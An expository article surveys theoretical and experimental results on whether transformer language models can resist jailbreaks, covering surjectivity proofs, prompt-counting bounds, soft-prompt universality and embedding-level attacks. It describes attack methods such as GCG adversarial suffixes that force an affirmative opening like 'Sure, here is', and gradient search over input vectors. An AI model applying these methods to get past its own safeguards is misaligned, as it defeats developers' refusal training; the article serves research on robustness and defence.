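# Theoretical limits on jailbreak resistance in simplified transformer models

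## The question and the simplified models used to study it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce an output its designers or instructions prohibit. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but people keep finding wordings that get past the refusal. Whether this can ever stop is partly a mathematical question. A language model with fixed weights is a function from inputs to outputs, so one can ask whether its possible outputs must include the prohibited ones.

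Researchers have studied the question with proofs about idealised transformers (simplified enough to make a proof possible), with small transformers whose weights they set by hand, and with experiments on trained models. Several results sound alike but are different claims. Most of the confusion goes away once the reader understands what a transformer computes and how many separate choices the phrase "an adversarial input always exists" leaves unspecified.

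### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Each token has an embedding, a vector of d real numbers that represents it. The model adds a second vector to the embedding to encode the token's position. A prompt of n tokens becomes a sequence of n vectors, a₁ to aₙ, and each layer turns one such sequence into another of the same length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proofs about transformers, defines the whole architecture in these terms.

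Attention is the one part of a layer in which positions exchange information. It uses three matrices of learned weights, the query matrix Q, the key matrix K and the value matrix V:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(a)_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,Va_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((Qa_i)\cdot(Ka_j)/\sqrt d\right)}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp\left((Qa_i)\cdot(Ka_k)/\sqrt d\right)}$$

For position i, the layer scores every position j up to and including i by taking the inner product of the query Qaᵢ with the key Kaⱼ. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors Vaⱼ. If two positions score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A weight is always positive, however low the score. Real models run several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel and add up the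 results.

A feed-forward block follows attention and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(x, 0) to each entry. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds another constant vector.

Attention and feed-forward layers are each combined with a residual connection and layer normalisation (LN), both of which are important in the proofs. A residual connection adds a layer's input x unchanged to its output f(x), giving x + f(x). Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, rescales the result to a fixed size, then stretches and shifts it by learned constants. Multiplying the input by a thousand hardly changes the normalised vector. The common "pre-layer" form computes x + f(LN(x)), so f only receives vectors of limited size, while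 the residual connection carries x at its original size. The older "post-layer" form, LN(x + f(x)), limits the size of the output. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) describes GPT-3 as a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, both in the pre-layer form.

The output layer takes the vector at the last position and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

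### Greedy decoding and sampling

The network outputs a probability for each token, and a separate rule picks one. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is a. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, which here are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. A temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax. Low temperatures push sampling towards the greedy choice, and high temperatures make the probabilities more even. With either rule, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, until the rule picks a special end token.

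Greedy decoding therefore makes the model a deterministic function of the prompt, while sampling does not. Many deployed systems fall between the two by sampling from a truncated distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes top-p sampling as the default in commercial chat systems.

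### One question, five choices

F_θ denotes the function that a model with weights θ computes. A claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable then has the form "for certain weights θ and certain outputs y, there is an input x of a permitted kind and length with F_θ(x) = y." The weights, the outputs, and the permitted kind and length of input can each be specified in several ways, and the equation assumes that the model is deterministic.

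| Choice | Options | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | some, almost all, all | whether the claim covers a trained model or only a constructed one |
| Inputs | free vectors, tokens, a suffix to a fixed prompt | whether a person at a keyboard could enter the attack |
| Length | unlimited, or at most n positions | how many different inputs the attacker has |
| Outputs | every string, one given string, any member of a harmful set | whether success amounts to harm |
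| Certainty | certain (greedy decoding), possible (sampling) | whether the claim has any content |

**Weights.** Research on expressivity studies what a model can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. A theorem of this kind, for or against robustness, may therefore apply only to a single hand-built model. Results usually can't be proved for all weights, because a network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer to every prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab prove their results for almost all weights, meaning that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. They argue that training is random enough to make landing on an exception exceedingly unlikely. This is plausible for ordinary training, but they assume it rather than prove it. A developer who deliberately imposed an exact constraint on the weights could end up with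 one of the exceptions.

Some proofs let the attacker feed arbitrary vectors into the first layer, whereas real users type tokens, which map to a finite set of embeddings. Every token prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so a model that withstands all vector attacks withstands all token attacks. But a successful vector attack may have no token equivalent, because the vectors it uses may lie far from every token's embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems assume control of the embeddings and do not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

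The attacker may have even less control, because a chatbot's operator places the user's text inside a longer prompt, with instructions the user cannot edit. An adversarial suffix is a sequence of tokens or vectors appended to a prompt to change the model's behaviour. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the term. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements in the suffix, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a target text. Zou, Wang and colleagues also looked for a single suffix that works for many prompts. Formally, this swaps the order of two quantifiers, so that "for every prompt there is a suffix that works" becomes "there is one suffix that works for every prompt", which is much harder to satisfy.

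**Length.** With a vocabulary of M tokens, there are Mⁿ prompts of exactly n tokens. Greedy decoding maps each prompt to a single output, so these prompts can reach at most Mⁿ outputs, whatever the model's weights are. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can use prompts of any length. It also doesn't apply to one who can choose vectors directly instead of tokens, because even one position then allows infinitely many inputs. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack with a length limit. The attacker gets a budget of p extra positions after a fixed prompt, and must use them to make the model break the rules given in that prompt. The attacker can fill these positions with any real vectors.

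**Outputs.** The broadest version of the question is whether every possible output can be produced by some input. A function with this property is called surjective. Researchers have proved that some transformer components are surjective when their inputs can be any vectors. A surjective model can produce every output, including harmful ones. But a model that isn't surjective may still be unsafe because, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, the outputs it can't produce may all be harmless.

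The other extreme is to target one exact string. Zou and colleagues found this too narrow for a practical attack, because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well and the model may assign some of them a far higher probability than the chosen one. They instead targeted an affirmative opening that repeats the request, expecting the model to then supply the rest.

An attacker normally wants any one of a set of harmful responses, so someone has to define what belongs to the set. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a human, another model or a program that looks for certain words. A definition of success can be exact and still have nothing to do with safety, as in the paper's example of defining undesirable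 behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so its meaning also depends on the judge. In the small models of Xue and colleagues, an attempt counts only if the model's successive outputs match the intended sequence exactly. In tests on chatbots, it usually counts if a judge finds that the model complied. Neither rate alone settles the existence question. A single success proves that an input exists for that prompt, but a rate of zero shows only that this search didn't find one.

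### Why "possible" is not enough

The exponential of any finite score is positive, so softmax gives every token a probability above zero at every step and at every temperature. The probability of a finite string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Under plain sampling, every prompt can therefore produce every finite string, including prohibited ones, even without an adversary.

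In the three-token example, if the scores stay the same at each step, the string "ccc" has a probability of about 1 in 23,000, and a string of a hundred c's has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. Greedy decoding never produces either. The statement "a harmful output is possible" is thus true of any model with a softmax output, so it cannot be used to distinguish a carefully trained model from a careless one. A more informative claim would be that greedy decoding yields the output, or that its probability exceeds some threshold. The original statement also becomes somewhat more informative under truncation, which sets the probability of the discarded tokens to exactly zero. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) therefore groups greedy, top-k and top-p decoding together as rules that consider only part of the vocabulary at each step.

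Greedy decoding is still not the right test of a deployed system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a jailbreak prompt whose greedy completion passed automatic filters and human inspection, but repeated sampling produced several harmful completions. If a prompt yields a harmful completion 5% of the time, ten independent samples have about a 40% chance of including at least one. A success rate based on an attack's best result from many samples therefore measures something different from a rate based on one sample, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the two.

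### The model that repeats

A model that reliably follows the instruction "repeat this text" will output any string placed after it, as long as the prompt and reply fit into the model's context. The prompt uses ordinary tokens and is only slightly longer than the string. Every such string is therefore reachable, and under greedy decoding the output is certain. Under a literal reading of the definitions, this is about as complete a failure as possible.

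But an attacker who extracts a recipe for a poison this way learns nothing, because they have to type in the recipe first. Jiang and Haghtalab discuss this as a limit on what their results imply for text, since an attacker cannot use this method to obtain private data or dangerous knowledge that they do not already have. They add that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is also surjective but not dangerous.

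Reachability still matters for two reasons. First, an attacker may need to know only the beginning of the output. Suffix attacks force the model to open with "Sure, here is", and the continuation may contain information the attacker lacked. Second, when a model steers a robot or a drone, its output is a movement, so an attacker who already knows the destructive trajectory still achieves their goal by making the machine carry it out. For text, however, a proof that every string is reachable is much weaker than a proof that a model will reveal what it was trained to withhold.

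### What the simplifications remove

Theorists study simplified transformers because the full architecture is hard to analyze exactly, and they usually start by simplifying attention. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the exponentials in softmax, which have led many researchers to use hard attention instead. Hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, and in the "average" variant, tied positions share the weight equally. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0. A hard-attention model can therefore ignore an adversarial token completely, whereas softmax always leaves a little attention on every position. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that average hard attention and softmax attention are nevertheless equally expressive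 in models with fixed precision and no position vectors.

Other proofs leave out layer normalisation. Xue and colleagues do so in their model, which has one layer and one attention head, and they note that this simplifies the construction without making the model more expressive. But two designs that can compute the same things may still differ in how easily an input disturbs them. Without normalisation, a vector with enormous entries enters the attention computation at full size, and an attacker who can choose vectors freely can exploit that.

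Exact arithmetic removes rounding, but it lets a single real or rational number hold an unlimited amount of information, which no computer's number format can do. With a fixed number of bits, attention weights spread evenly over a long enough prompt all round down to zero. Strobl and colleagues report that many authors settle on a precision that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. They also defend assuming unlimited length, which removes the context window, on the grounds that practical windows keep growing and some of the theoretical limits already appear on short strings.

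Papers combine these simplifications differently. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) assumes exact rational numbers and average hard attention but keeps pre-layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab keep softmax attention, normalisation and the full stack of blocks, but idealise the attacker, who may choose any vectors as input. This removes the main obstacle a real attacker faces, which is having to build the input from the model's vocabulary. A deployed chatbot may also have a filter that discards harmful text after the model produces it, and a theorem about which outputs the network can reach does not show which of them the filter would let through.

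## Proofs in which the attacker chooses the input vectors

Suppose an attacker can skip the tokeniser and feed any vectors into a transformer's first layer. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this attacker can get any sequence of output vectors from a GPT-style transformer, whatever the model learned in training. Their short proof relies on the residual connection and normalisation. The result doesn't apply directly to generated text, because a language model also has to turn its output vector into a token and feed that token back in, and both steps limit what the attacker can produce.

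### The meaning of "almost always surjective"

A transformer with n positions maps a sequence of n vectors, each with d entries, to another sequence of the same size. Jiang and Haghtalab call a class of networks almost always surjective if, for almost all weights, almost every output has an input that produces it. In both cases, "almost" means that any exceptions form a set of zero volume.

The class of functions f(x) = wx is almost always surjective, because f reaches every number unless w = 0, and a single point has no length on the line of possible weights. But f(x) = wx² misses all the negative numbers when w is positive and all the positive ones when w is negative.

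A class that fails the definition may still contain many surjective networks, since failure only means that the non-surjective ones have positive volume, which may be tiny.

Training tends to push weight matrices towards low rank, so they shrink some directions almost to zero. This raises a worry about the definition, because a matrix that shrank a direction all the way to zero could not reach every output. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that in practice these directions shrink without vanishing, so every output stays reachable, though some need very large or unusual inputs.

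### Why a pre-layer block reaches every vector

A pre-layer-norm block computes g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where f is an attention layer or a feed-forward layer. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective if f is continuous.

The first step of the proof is to show that the layer can add only a limited amount to its input. Layer normalisation stretches and shifts a vector by learned constants γ and β, and its output LN(x) is never longer than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, however long x is. A continuous function on a closed ball is bounded, so there is a number M with ‖f(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every x.

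Now fix a target y. The block maps x to y exactly when

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

If F(x) denotes the right-hand side, the attacker needs a fixed point of F, a point that F maps to itself. Since f(LN(x)) is never longer than M, F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the closed ball of radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point, so the input the attacker needs exists. In one dimension, the theorem holds because a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal of a square and ends on or below it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

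A one-dimensional block with tanh as its normalisation illustrates the proof. Tanh is a plausible choice because the theorem also covers DyT, a tanh-based replacement for layer normalisation. Let g(x) = x − 3tanh(x) and let the target be 0.5. The bounded part never exceeds 3 in size, so M = 3 and R = 4.5. The map F(x) = 0.5 + 3tanh(x) only takes values between −2.5 and 3.5, which lie inside the interval from −4.5 to 4.5. Starting from 0 and applying F repeatedly gives 0.5, 1.89, 3.37 and 3.49, where it settles, and g(3.49) is about 0.5. The inputs −0.26 and −2.46 also work. However, repeated application does not always converge, and Brouwer's theorem provides no general method for finding the fixed point.

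The term −3tanh(x) always lies between −3 and 3, but with the residual term x added, the output reaches 10 at an input of about 13. Training could change the 3 to 300 or replace the tanh term with some other bounded continuous function, but the residual term would still outweigh it for large enough x. This is why safety training doesn't affect the conclusion. The proof holds for any weights. Even if training set all of a layer's weights to zero, the block would return its input unchanged and still be surjective.

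The same proof works for a whole sequence if one treats its n vectors as a single vector with nd entries. The function f may then mix information between positions, as attention does. A composition of surjective functions is also surjective, so the result extends to a full stack of blocks.

Continuity depends on a small constant that textbook descriptions of normalisation often omit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, give the formula for RMS normalisation, a common variant that does not subtract the mean:

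$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{mean}(x^2)}}$$

Programmers add the small positive ε to avoid dividing by zero. In one dimension without ε, RMSNorm gives +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x, with a jump at zero. A block that computed x + 3·RMSNorm(x) would then produce only outputs above 3 or below −3. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the jump becomes a steep but continuous slope, and the block outputs 0.5 at x ≈ 0.00053. All the outputs between −2.9 and 2.9 come from inputs within about 0.011 of zero, so coarse rounding of the input would make most of them unreachable again.

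### Results for other components

The older post-layer form, LN(x + f(x)), can't output every vector, because normalisation comes last. Jiang and Haghtalab show that one kind of post-layer feed-forward block can almost always produce every vector that normalisation allows, but they leave stacks of such blocks to future work.

Linear attention drops the exponentials from softmax attention to make long inputs cheaper. Jiang and Haghtalab study a version called Retention and prove that it is almost always surjective. They construct the input one position at a time. Once the earlier vectors are in place, a change of variables turns the output at the next position into

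$$f(x)=Mx+(x^\top Nx)\,x,$$

where M and N are matrices that depend on the weights and, for M, on the earlier positions. In one dimension this is mx + nx³, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity or the reverse, and so passes through every number.

In higher dimensions the proof uses the Brouwer degree, which counts the solutions of an equation inside a region, each with a plus or minus sign. The count stays the same under any continuous change to the equation, as long as no solution crosses the region's boundary. For f(x) = 0, the solutions other than x = 0 come in pairs x and −x with equal signs, so they contribute an even number. In the simplest case, x = 0 contributes plus or minus one, which makes the total odd. For almost all weights, f(x) grows without limit as x does, so some ball is large enough that no solution reaches its boundary while the target moves from 0 to y. The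 count for y is then also odd, so it is not zero and a solution exists.

For some weights, softmax attention on its own cannot produce every output, whatever inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose the vectors have a single entry, with K = V = 1 and Q = −1. The first output equals the first input, so an attacker who wants a first output of 0 must set a₁ = 0. The second output is then a₂/(1 + exp(a₂²)), which never exceeds about 0.28. Increasing a₂ makes the position's value larger, but the attention weight on it shrinks much faster. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in any dimension, for a positive volume of weights, the second output is bounded whenever the first is.

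Some two-layer feed-forward networks with the activation max(x, 0) also can't produce every output. Their hidden units never output negative numbers, so if all the weights leading to one output entry are positive, that entry can't fall below its added constant. The same argument works for the GeLU activation used in GPT-2, which dips slightly below zero but has a minimum. Such weights occupy a positive but very small volume of the space of possible weights. With 3,000 hidden units and random signs, the probability that all the weights leading to a given entry are positive is about 10⁻⁹⁰³. The result rules out a general theorem for feed-forward networks, but it gives little reason to think that a trained one has gaps of this kind.

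Neither failure matters inside a pre-layer block, because the residual connection means the attention or feed-forward layer only has to be continuous.

### When the output goes back in

In the proofs so far, the attacker chooses every input vector and the model runs only once, whereas a chatbot runs its model again for each token of its reply. Jiang and Haghtalab examine a simplified version of this process, in which the program appends the first output vector b₁ to the input unchanged and runs the model again to get b₂. They prove that no pre-layer transformer can produce every pair (b₁, b₂), whatever its weights and however long the prompt.

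The reason is the same bound that made a single pass surjective. Each block changes the vector at a position by a limited amount, so the whole stack changes it by at most some constant C. In the second run, b₁ is the input at the last position and b₂ is the output there, so they can differ by at most C. No choice of input vectors can therefore produce a pair with b₁ = 0 and b₂ longer than C. In the tanh example, C = 3, so after a first output of 0.5, the second must lie between −2.5 and 3.5, even if attention lets the earlier inputs influence it.

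Jiang and Haghtalab call this limitation "arguably reassuring". The theorem doesn't exactly describe a real language model, which feeds back the embedding of the chosen token instead of the raw output vector. But the bound still applies, so the output vector at the new position lies within C of the chosen token's embedding, whatever vectors the attacker placed earlier. Whether this excludes any particular next token depends on the weights and the size of C.

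Robots are more exposed. In one published design for controlling a walking robot, a transformer receives a new observation before each action, along with all the earlier observations and actions. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that an attacker who controls the observations can induce almost any sequence of actions, because the attacker can choose a new input at every step. Deterministic diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through repeated small corrections, are also almost always surjective. The attacker chooses the starting noise and cares only about the final image, so the constraints on the intermediate steps don't matter.

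### The GPT-2 demonstration

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words from the vocabulary.

Their program found the input one position at a time. For each position, it started with a zero vector and took 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the model's output at that position close to a vector that decodes to the desired token. It then kept that input vector fixed and moved on to the next position. The search took about ten seconds per token and worked for all 45 targets.

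The attacker in this experiment controlled the input vector at every position and needed one vector for each token of the target. The program read the sentence from GPT-2's outputs at each position and never fed GPT-2's own tokens back in. Everything specific to the 37-word sentence came from the attacker. The result shows that GPT-2 can map suitable vectors to those words, but not that anyone could prompt GPT-2 to write them.

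Jiang and Haghtalab argue that if a model can produce a sentence published years after its training, then output alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, at least when the inputs are unusual. This matters in copyright disputes, where people sometimes rely on such evidence.

### From output vectors to tokens

Even in a single run, the theorem gives the attacker an output vector, but the attacker wants a particular token. Jiang and Haghtalab get from the vector to the token by aiming for a very long output vector that points along the chosen token's own embedding h. If h has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's embedding, lengthening the vector pushes the chosen token's probability towards one.

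But Finlayson and colleagues note that virtually all widely used language models have one more normalisation between the last block and the output layer. It removes this extra length. They show that it restricts the token scores to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse or, because of ε, to points just inside it. So the attacker can still choose the vector's direction, but can't make the token's probability approach one by making the vector longer.

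For greedy decoding, direction is usually enough, since multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The exception is due to the constants β that layer normalisation adds at the end. *Traveling Words* (2023), a geometric study of transformers, describes their effect as a bias towards certain tokens, whatever the input. A strong enough bias can make a token unreachable. Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings 1 and −1, and normalisation returns a number s between −1 and 1, to which the model adds β = 2. The sum is always positive, so the model always chooses the first token. Without the normalisation, s could be −3, which would select the second.

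The output layer can also make a token unreachable. It scores each token by taking the inner product of the final vector with that token's output vector. Suppose token D's output vector is the average of the output vectors for tokens A, B and C. D's score is then always the average of the other three scores, so it can never be the highest. More generally, a token can never come first if its output vector is a weighted average of the others, which means it lies inside their convex hull. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens "unargmaxable". The problem can arise because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while the vectors have only hundreds or thousands of entries.

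Grivas and colleagues looked for unreachable tokens in 150 published models. For each token, they ran a fast search for a vector that puts it first. If the search failed, they used an exact method that either found one or proved that none exists. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, but almost all of these tokens were rare fragments such as stray characters. Their experiments with random weights help explain why such tokens are uncommon. With 10,000 tokens, they expect no unreachable ones once the vectors have more than about 30 entries.

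Their search allowed any final vector with entries between −100 and 100. A final normalisation is more restrictive, so a token that passes the test may still be unreachable in the complete model. Jiang and Haghtalab provide more direct evidence for GPT-2, since the program reached all 650 words in their random strings. Unreachable tokens would make a poor defence anyway, because harmful instructions consist mostly of ordinary words that a useful model must be able to produce.

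When the inputs are tokens instead of free vectors, a transformer cannot be surjective onto vectors, because all token prompts can be written in a single infinite list and no such list can cover every vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that standard transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different token prompts lead to different vectors at the last position. This does not imply surjectivity, since an injective model can still miss nearly all possible outputs.

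### Generating long texts from a few vectors

The theorems do not establish how much text an attacker can control once the model starts continuing from its own tokens, but several experiments have measured it. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that an attacker who controls the internal vectors of a single token can dictate up to about a hundred of the tokens that follow.

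Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) got much further with a newer model in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust one input vector until the model predicted a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, at over 99% accuracy, and for 792 tokens of random words. But they measured accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones.

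Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, applied a stricter test in which the model generated greedily from its own tokens and only exact reproductions counted. They used one to five free vectors and models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For a given number of vectors, nearly all attempts succeeded up to a certain length, and beyond it the success rate fell sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Random strings showed the same pattern, but with shorter limits than text from books.

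Meyer and colleagues explain the limit with a counting argument. Suppose all input vectors lie within a radius r, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε (here the spacing of the number format, not the constant in normalisation). Then m vectors of d entries offer at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

distinguishable inputs, which is also the largest number of strings that greedy decoding can generate. The number of possible strings, meanwhile, multiplies by the size of the vocabulary with every extra token. Past a certain length, the reachable strings are a rapidly vanishing share of the total. Kuratov and colleagues give an example of the scale. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, which is enough to specify at most 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

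The simplest form of Meyer and colleagues' theoretical bound is 8 to 20 times the measured limit, depending on the model. The bound is still 5 to 11 times the measured limit after they correct for the region that the vectors actually occupy and for some tokens being easier to reach than others.

This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, who assume exact arithmetic, allow vectors of any size, and have the attacker supply one vector for each output. Their existence theorem is somewhat weaker on a real computer, where the required input may fall between two representable numbers. Meyer and colleagues also show that if greedy decoding can't produce a string from any input, the string never has a probability above 50% under sampling. If it did, each of its tokens would be the most probable one at its step, and greedy decoding would produce the string.

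They extend the bound to prompts of any length by assuming that a model can't tell apart two prompts whose vectors are distributed in nearly the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption is not trivial. Under it, the number of reachable strings is finite, but for realistic values of d the bound is too large to have any practical bearing on jailbreaks.

Finite precision is therefore a weak defence. A forced opening such as "Sure, here is" is only a few tokens long, far fewer than a single vector can determine. The experiments used book passages and random strings, not text that a model had learned to refuse. But random strings are about as improbable as text can be, so low probability alone doesn't seem to stop this kind of attack.

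### How far the theorem supports an attack

Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorem is about existence. An input that produces a harmful output may exist but be infeasible to find, and in the worst case the search may be intractable. They think this offers little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets and the steady supply of jailbreaks suggests that computation is seldom the obstacle. But most of the jailbreaks they have in mind are token prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover. These jailbreaks show that models are vulnerable in practice, though surjectivity may not be the reason.

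They also acknowledge that the attacker must already know the target output, or at least its opening. They write an output with a forced opening as y = ab, where a is the known opening, such as "Certainly! Here is", and b is the harmful content that this opening makes more likely.

The theorem does not fully support this argument. If the harmful request stays fixed and the attacker adds one free vector at the end, the fixed-point argument still works for that position. The attacker can therefore choose the output vector there and, apart from the exceptions above, the first token of the reply. The second token comes from a position that holds the embedding of the first, which the attacker can influence only indirectly, through attention. The proof therefore guarantees "Certainly" but not the rest of the opening. It also doesn't guarantee that b will follow, since that depends on what the model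 has learned. In a typical chatbot, even the first token isn't guaranteed, because the software places a marker for the start of the assistant's turn after the user's input, and the attacker does not control that position. The evidence that attackers can force a whole opening comes from experiments.

Jiang and Haghtalab use their result to compare two approaches to safety. One trains the model not to produce harmful outputs, through fine-tuning on human feedback or similar methods, and the other uses a separate output filter. Developers like the first approach because it adds no delay when the model is in use. But training only changes the weights, and a pre-layer transformer is surjective whatever its weights, so Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that training alone is not a sufficient defence. The theorem doesn't cover filters, which have theoretical limits of their own.

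How much this matters depends on who can supply vectors. Anyone who runs an openly released model themselves can do so, but they can also retrain the model or leave out the filter, so supplying vectors adds little to their options. A user of a hosted chatbot can normally send only text. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* points out that systems that accept images or retrieved documents may fall in between, because some insert such data directly as vectors. Even there, an attacker who controls an image can usually produce only the vectors that the image encoder can output, while the theorem assumes that every vector is available.

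## Proofs about prompts made of tokens

A user who types text can choose only from the model's vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length, and short prompts cannot produce most outputs. But other theorems show that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with fixed weights compute almost anything. Most of these concern weights that the theorists chose for that purpose, and many replace the prompt's tokens with arbitrary vectors.

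### Counting prompts and outputs

GPT-2's vocabulary has V = 50,257 tokens. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so ten-token prompts can produce at most V¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ different outputs. There are V²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of them, whatever the weights are.

Sampling changes the count only slightly. For a given prompt, at most 100 replies can each have a probability of 1% or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Ten-token prompts can therefore give a probability of 1% or more to at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of the 20-token strings. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the permitted prompt length grows more slowly than the answer length, every transformer has long answers that no permitted prompt makes likely. The answer length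 at which this starts depends on the vocabulary size, the permitted prompt length and the required probability, but not on the weights. The result also holds when the prompt can be a fixed fraction of the answer's length, as long as that fraction is slightly below one.

This protects very little, because almost all of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish. If fluent text allows about ten plausible tokens at each step, there are only 10²⁰ fluent strings of 20 tokens, and 10⁴⁷ prompts are more than enough to reach all of them. A harmful meaning also has many wordings. A recipe with 100 places where either of two words would do has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and the attacker needs only one. The bound also rules out nothing once the prompt is as long as the output.

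### Vectors that make one attention head imitate any function

Researchers use "prompting" for several kinds of input. A hard prompt consists of tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of free vectors placed before the embedded input, and "prompt tuning" means searching for a good one. Prefix-tuning inserts free vectors into every attention layer, which gives the attacker more control than in the proofs about input vectors.

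Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, study prefixes of this last kind. They prove that the weights of a single attention head can be fixed so that, for any continuous function on a sphere, some prefix makes the head approximate that function as closely as desired. The input x is a vector of length one, and the same prefix must work for every x. A jailbreak requires much less, since it only has to produce one bad output.

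In the proof, each prefix vector contains a control point pₖ, also on the sphere, and a value vₖ. In a simplified head without the softmax denominator, the output is

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\,x\cdot p_k}\,v_k .$$

The inner product x·pₖ is largest when x and pₖ coincide. With λ = 10, a control point at x has a coefficient of about 22,000, one at 60 degrees to x has about 148, and one at a right angle has 1. Each prefix vector therefore affects the output mainly in its own neighbourhood. To approximate a function f, one spreads control points over the sphere and makes each vₖ proportional to f(pₖ). A larger λ makes the neighbourhoods smaller, so the approximation can be sharper but needs more points. Petrov and colleagues show that an ordinary attention head can do the same if x, the control points and the values are stored in separate coordinates and the softmax denominator is kept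 nearly constant.

The prefix may have to be extremely long. For an error of ε on a sphere of dimension m ≥ 8, the proof guarantees that a length of order

$$\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$$

is enough. With m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by about 10¹¹⁴. This is an upper bound, and much shorter prefixes may work. For functions of whole sequences, the construction needs a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

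Petrov and colleagues describe their weights as "constructed rather than trained", although the paper's title includes the word "pretrained". The weights are also constructed in an earlier theorem from *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), which proves that some transformer can approximate every sequence function of limited steepness when given the right soft prompt. That construction stores a list of possible functions in the weights, so higher precision requires a deeper network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompts needed by a specially built eight-layer transformer, but uses an unusual activation function in the first layer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that one earlier construction needs a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two tiny input-output pairs. *Fundamental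 Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality for a transformer with a single attention layer and a single head, and also proves that such a model needs exponentially many soft-prompt vectors to memorise arbitrary datasets.

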